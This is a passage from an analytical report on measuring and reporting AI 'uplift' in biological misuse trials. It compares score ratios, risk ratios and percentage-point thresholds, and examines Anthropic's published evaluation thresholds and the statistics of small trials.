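Critics object that nobody knows these inputs well enough to multiply them. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* accepts that chatbots probably make some steps easier, but concludes that a risk manager can't judge whether the increase is acceptable without knowing its size. It recommends ranking capabilities by level of concern rather than expecting a quantitative answer. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in methods and transparency. The 2025 laboratory trial has since improved the evidence on novices' skills, but it provides no evidence on how many people would attempt an attack.

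Righetti's own evidence supports much of this objection. For the poison ricin, public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some specialists he consulted believe that more than 10 people a year intend to use it. His 90% range for the annual probability of an epidemic with AI is 0.15% to 12.75%. His reviewers' estimates differed by about tenfold for the number of people, a hundredfold for the probability of an epidemic, and a thousandfold for expected deaths. Forecasters also have little chance to learn from their mistakes when events are rare.

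His reply is that developers and governments have to decide on safeguards anyway, and a model at least makes clear which assumptions they disagree on. Some decisions also don't require much precision. Even if his estimate of the added harm were a thousand times too high, the true figure would still be 12 deaths a year, which he would value at about $105 million. A safeguard that prevented all of those deaths for less than that would be worth having. But this argument can justify cheap precautions against almost any imagined catastrophe, so it needs a believable account of how AI would contribute. It also can't settle whether a very costly restriction is worthwhile, since that depends on whether the estimate is roughly right or a thousand times too high.

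Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of expected harm. If an epidemic would kill a tenth as many people as Righetti assumes, the benefit of every safeguard that prevents epidemics falls tenfold, and their ranking stays the same. Uncertainty about the number of attempts also cancels out, unless one of the safeguards also discourages people from trying.

Replacing numbers with words such as "low" and "medium" would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. In the institute's later survey, a quarter of respondents put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Many people in both groups might have called the risk "low" and agreed that AI would double it, but their estimates of the added harm would still have differed by a factor of at least 200.

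## Reporting uplift and setting thresholds: multiples or percentage points

A developer that wants to act on a misuse trial has to decide beforehand which results would be worrying. Anthropic has published numerical thresholds for this, which it first stated as multiples of the control group's result. It applied them to the average scores that graders gave to written plans. Ratios of scores behave differently from risk ratios, which are ratios of success rates.

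### How developers have stated uplift

The early studies reported uplift as a difference in average scores. In OpenAI's 2024 study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on biological threat tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked their answers on a ten-point scale. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND's 2024 study compared the average scores of attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Teams using one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams and teams using another scored slightly above them, but these differences were not significant either.

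Both studies tested models from 2023, and RAND's participants had to work around refusals. Anthropic later removed its models' safeguards for its own trials. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts the lack of a significant difference in 2023 with the much higher scores of people who used Claude 4 models. Few other developers have published anything comparable. Of the seven companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had conducted a human uplift trial.

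Anthropic described that trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that accompanied the model's release in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic summarised these results as uplifts of 1.70× and 2.53×.

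In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a second series of trials, in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic gave the AI groups' scores and the multiples, so the control groups' scores in the table are the AI groups' scores divided by the multiples.

| Trial | Score without AI | Score with AI | Ratio | Difference |
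|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acquisition plan, Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Acquisition plan, Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |
| Virology protocol, Sonnet 3.7 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.8 points |
| Virology protocol, Opus 4 | 27.4% | 49.8% | 1.82 | 22.4 points |
| Virology protocol, Opus 4.5 | 33.9% | 66.8% | 1.97 | 32.9 points |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the ratio on the virology protocol rose by 8%, while the difference rose by almost half. A reader who saw only the ratios would think progress had nearly stopped. One reason the ratio rose less is that both groups in the later trial had four days instead of two, which probably helped the control group too.

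### Why a ratio of scores is not a risk ratio

A success rate of zero means that nobody succeeded, while a rubric score of zero means that a plan earned none of the points its graders chose to offer. Different graders could have offered points for easier or harder things. The zero on the Celsius scale was also chosen, which is why 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

Suppose that everyone in the Opus 4 trial earned 10 points from rubric items so easy that nobody missed them. Deloitte could have dropped those items, or added another 10 points' worth, without changing what anyone wrote.

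| Rubric | Points without AI | Points with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 easy points removed | 15 of 90 | 53 of 90 | 3.5 | 38 points |
| As graded | 25 of 100 | 63 of 100 | 2.5 | 38 points |
| 10 easy points added | 35 of 110 | 73 of 110 | 2.1 | 38 points |

The same plans could be rated 2.1 or 3.5 times as good. The difference stays at 38 rubric points, but its share of the maximum varies from 35% to 42%. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of participants' scores removes the effect of both choices, but the result depends on how much participants vary in ability. None of these calculations corrects the rubric's weights, which count ten points for background reading as much as ten points for the step at which most projects fail.

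Average scores can also double even when no plan would work. Suppose a project has ten essential steps, each worth 10 points, and everyone in the control group gets four steps right while everyone in the AI group gets eight. The average rises from 40 to 80, but every plan still fails, so the risk difference is zero and the risk ratio is undefined. Something similar happened in the Opus 4 trial, where every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

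The reverse is possible too. Suppose all ten people in a control group score 50 and fail. With AI, two people score 100 and succeed, while bad advice lowers the other eight to 37.5. The average is 50 in both groups, so the ratio of scores is 1, but the success rate rises from 0% to 20%. A ratio of scores is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk ratio. To measure success, graders need to record how many plans had no critical failure, as well as the average score.

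A score ratio can sound more like a success rate when it is retold. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on an online forum, reports that Opus 4 "enhanced human performance by 2.53×" and that this was enough to trigger Anthropic's stricter safeguards. The essay leaves out the scores behind the ratio, 25% and 63%, and is wrong about the threshold, which 2.53 did not reach.

### Testing a threshold stated as a multiple

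In its threat analysis for Opus 4, Anthropic treated an uplift of 5× or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", as significant additional risk and 2.8× or less as acceptable. It acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real attacks, but used similar thresholds for them as a precaution.

The upper threshold, five times the control score of 25%, was out of reach. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a threshold of 125% makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%.

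The "raw uplift" condition may not have helped. Ho and Berg guess that it means the difference between the two scores divided by the AI group's score, which is the formula for the attributable fraction applied to points instead of people. A ratio of 5 gives exactly 0.8, so the two conditions would be equivalent. If raw uplift instead means the simple difference between the scores, the AI group would have needed to score 105%.

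Anthropic's precaution was therefore less cautious than it looked. Easy laboratory tasks leave even less room for a large multiple. Anthropic reports that in its 2024 laboratory trial of basic protocols, all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

The lower threshold of 2.8 was reachable, but the trial was too small to show which side of it Opus 4 was on. Anthropic reports scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the group with AI. If the 13 points are standard deviations and each group had nine people, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.6. If they are 95% confidence limits, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals contain 2.8. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the estimated ratio would have been above 2.8 even with no change in the AI group's score.

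Although 2.53× was below its 2.8× threshold, Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out needing its AI Safety Level 3 protections, and other tests of the model supported the same conclusion. That was sensible given how imprecise the data were. Ho and Berg also think the decision was largely justified, although they found the evaluations too opaque to count as strong evidence.

The Opus 4.5 trial came even closer to its threshold. Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift above 2× would be an important signal, and the result was 1.97×. The control group had 11 people, and if one of them had scored about six percentage points lower, the uplift would have reached 2×. Anthropic had also set a second threshold, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the AI group. The average was 5.8, so that result was less sensitive to one person's score.

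Counts of successes, unlike scores, have a meaningful zero, but the multiple becomes unstable when the baseline is near zero. Suppose 1% of people can do a task, whether or not they use AI, and a trial puts 100 people in each group. If a developer acts on any observed ratio of 5 or more, and treats the ratio as infinite when only the AI group has successes, a useless AI system will cross the threshold 23% of the time. Adding 0.5 to each count when the control group has no successes reduces this to about 10%. The false alarm rate thus depends heavily on how the developer handles a control group with no successes, which few readers of a safety policy would think to ask about.

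Developers can guard against false alarms by treating a threshold as met only when the lower confidence limit exceeds it. But in the invented trial with 5 successes among 50 people with AI and none among 50 without it, the lower limit for the multiple was 1.36. A fivefold threshold would not have been met, although AI may have made an impossible task possible. Developers could instead require evidence that a model is below the threshold, by clearing it only when the upper limit is below the threshold, but they could then almost never clear a model with a small trial.

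Such a clearance can depend on a single control success. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the upper limit for the risk ratio was 2.62, just inside Anthropic's "acceptable" range of up to 2.8. With 4 control successes instead of 5, the same method would have given an upper limit of about 3.5. The upper limit for the risk difference would have risen only from 6.9 to 8.0 percentage points.

### Testing a threshold stated in percentage points

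A threshold of 10 percentage points requires 10 more successes per 100 people at any baseline up to 90%, and it is harder to cross by chance when success is rare. If each person in two groups of 100 has a 1% chance of success, the groups' success rates will almost never differ by 10 points.

A threshold set in percentage points can miss a new capability. If the threshold is a rise of more than 2 points, an AI system that raises success from 0% to 2% would not reach it. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people will try.

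A developer could better choose the threshold by using the harm formula, dividing the additional successes it would tolerate by the attempts it expects. If it would tolerate 0.1 additional successes and expects 100 attempts a year, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points. By the rule of three, ruling out a gain that small would take an AI group of about 3,000 people with no successes.

A developer can more easily rule out a small gain on the whole project by testing one step of it. If 2% of the people who pass that step could complete the rest, a gain of 5 points on the step corresponds to 0.1 points on the whole project. An AI group of 60 people with no successes would be enough to rule out a 5-point gain on the step. The developer must defend the 2% figure, but any threshold would require a similar assumption. Writing "5 points, because we assume 2% could finish" at least lets critics challenge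 the assumption.

### Combining measures, or using the assisted success rate

The next table applies three possible thresholds to five true changes in success rate.

| Success without and with AI | Fivefold increase | Gain of 10 points | Assisted rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% → 2% | undefined | no | no |
| 0.1% → 1% | yes | no | no |
| 5% → 20% | no | yes | yes |
| 25% → 100% | no | yes | yes |
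| 30% → 32% | no | no | yes |

A developer that required both a fivefold increase and a gain of 10 points would act on none of these, not even the case in which AI lets everyone succeed. A developer that required only one of the two would act on the middle three, and also on the first if it had decided in advance to treat any reliable rise from zero as a trigger. Requiring only one would produce more false alarms, so it makes more sense as a trigger for further testing than for expensive restrictions.

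The absolute gain from AI can't exceed the assisted success rate, p1, so if p1 is below 2%, the gain is below 2 points whatever the unaided rate is. A developer that only wants to rule out a large absolute gain could therefore put all its participants in the AI group, and recruit a control group only if many of them succeed. This approach can't rule out a large ratio. p1 is also high in the last row of the table, where AI hardly matters, so a high p1 should prompt a comparison with people who don't have the model.

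In April 2026, Anthropic replaced the multiple in its virology trial with an absolute benchmark for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It would consider the result notable if participants using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. The 12 participants using the model averaged 4.3, and the best protocol had two. The trial still had an internet-only control group of six people, but the benchmark did not depend on it.

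This is better than a ratio of scores because any one of the 18 critical failures would make the whole procedure fail. But you can't tell from an average of 1.8 how many protocols would work. If every protocol had one or two failures, none would work. If failures were scattered at random, about one protocol in six would have none. Counting the protocols without a critical failure would measure this directly. In this trial the count was 0 of 12, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

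Absolute results are also hard to compare between trials. Participants using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, but the two groups were made up of different people, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to do its 16 hours of work while the Opus 4.6 group had three. A control group under the same conditions helps separate the effects of such differences from those of a change in the model.

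### What the frameworks of 2026 specify

The safety frameworks that these trials serve mostly define their thresholds in words. Anthropic applied its two frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Under the definitions it used, a model crosses the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Neither definition includes a multiple, a number of percentage points or a success rate.

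The phrase "significantly help" is vague. The CB-2 threshold in force in April also used it, and Anthropic conceded that month that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave significant help by making people more productive. The newer wording about replacing experts is clearer. It compares the model with a specialist instead of with the internet, so it describes an absolute level of ability more than an uplift.

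The framework sets no numerical threshold, so the decision rests on judgement. Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1, and applied the corresponding protections anyway. In its trial on new chemical agents, seven chemists used the model and three worked without it. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no figure. Three people are too few to provide a useful baseline, because even if all three had failed, the true success rate without AI could have been as high as 63%.

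Anthropic does use numbers in its benchmarks for particular tests. Experts who try to plan an attack with the model rate its help from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 that it offers insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful signal for CB-1, and a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts (and no fewer than three) as one for CB-2. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, the biologists' median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. These ratings only rank the model's help, so a rise from 1 to 2 is neither a doubling nor a gain of any fixed size. For Claude Opus 5, in July, Anthropic ran no human trials, reasoning that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5.

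Anthropic still uses one multiple, in a different domain. To decide whether AI is speeding up AI research dangerously, it looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that is attributable to AI. A ratio suits this better than it suits misuse trials because a pace of zero means no progress on any scale, and the baseline pace is far from zero.

Other developers have been less specific. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for their individual biological evaluations. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post from June 2026, proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far AI has reduced particular bottlenecks. These levels would be easier to express as numbers because people overcome a single bottleneck often enough for the success rate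 to be measured.

### How readers respond to the two formats

The choice of format matters partly because people can draw different conclusions from the same result. In *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, Akl and colleagues (2011) combined 35 studies on this for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In a typical experiment, participants read about a treatment's benefit in either relative terms, such as "cuts the risk by half", or absolute terms, such as "cuts the risk from 2% to 1%". They then judged how large the benefit was or whether they would use the treatment.

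People saw the relative figure as larger than the absolute one, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and found it more persuasive, by about 0.7. They understood the two formats about equally well. Health professionals and the public responded alike, so technical training does little to prevent the effect. People understood the number needed to treat least well, which is a reason not to use "33 people with access per extra success" as the headline result of an uplift trial, even though the arithmetic is correct.

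A later review by Zipkin and colleagues (2014), *Evidence-based risk communication*, covered 91 studies. Unlike the earlier review, it found that absolute figures led to more accurate understanding than relative ones. As in the earlier review, absolute figures also seemed less likely to push people towards accepting a treatment.

These experiments mostly concerned treatments that reduce a risk, and participants often made hypothetical choices, so a safety team reading about an increase in dangerous capability might react differently. A reader who is alarmed by a tenfold increase may also be right if many people will attempt the task, so the greater persuasiveness of relative measures doesn't prove that readers are making an error. But the same trial shouldn't lead to different safeguards because one author wrote "ten times" and another wrote "0.9 points". Reporting both measures along with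 each group's results, as CONSORT 2025 advises, is an easy remedy.

### A model results paragraph

Researchers reporting uplift trials should also explain how they handled zeros and state the baseline they assume for the real task. The following paragraph is an example, based on the invented trial with 50 people in each group.

> Of the 50 people randomly assigned to each group, none in the control group completed the task (0%; 95% confidence interval 0% to 7.1%), compared with 5 in the AI group (10%; 4.3% to 21.4%). The risk difference, the preregistered primary measure, was 10 percentage points (0.9 to 21.4, Newcombe method). The risk ratio has no point estimate because the control group had no successes. A score interval for the ratio, calculated without adding anything to the counts, starts at 1.36 and has no upper limit. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, also preregistered, gave p = 0.028.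 The task represents one step of a longer project. The researchers assume that 2% of people who pass this step could complete the rest, with or without AI. On that assumption, the unaided success rate for the whole project is at most about 0.14%, and AI adds about 0.2 percentage points (0.02 to 0.43), or 2 successes per 1,000 attempts. This last interval reflects chance in the trial but not uncertainty about the 2%. If the true figure were 0.2%, AI would add 0.2 successes per 1,000 attempts.
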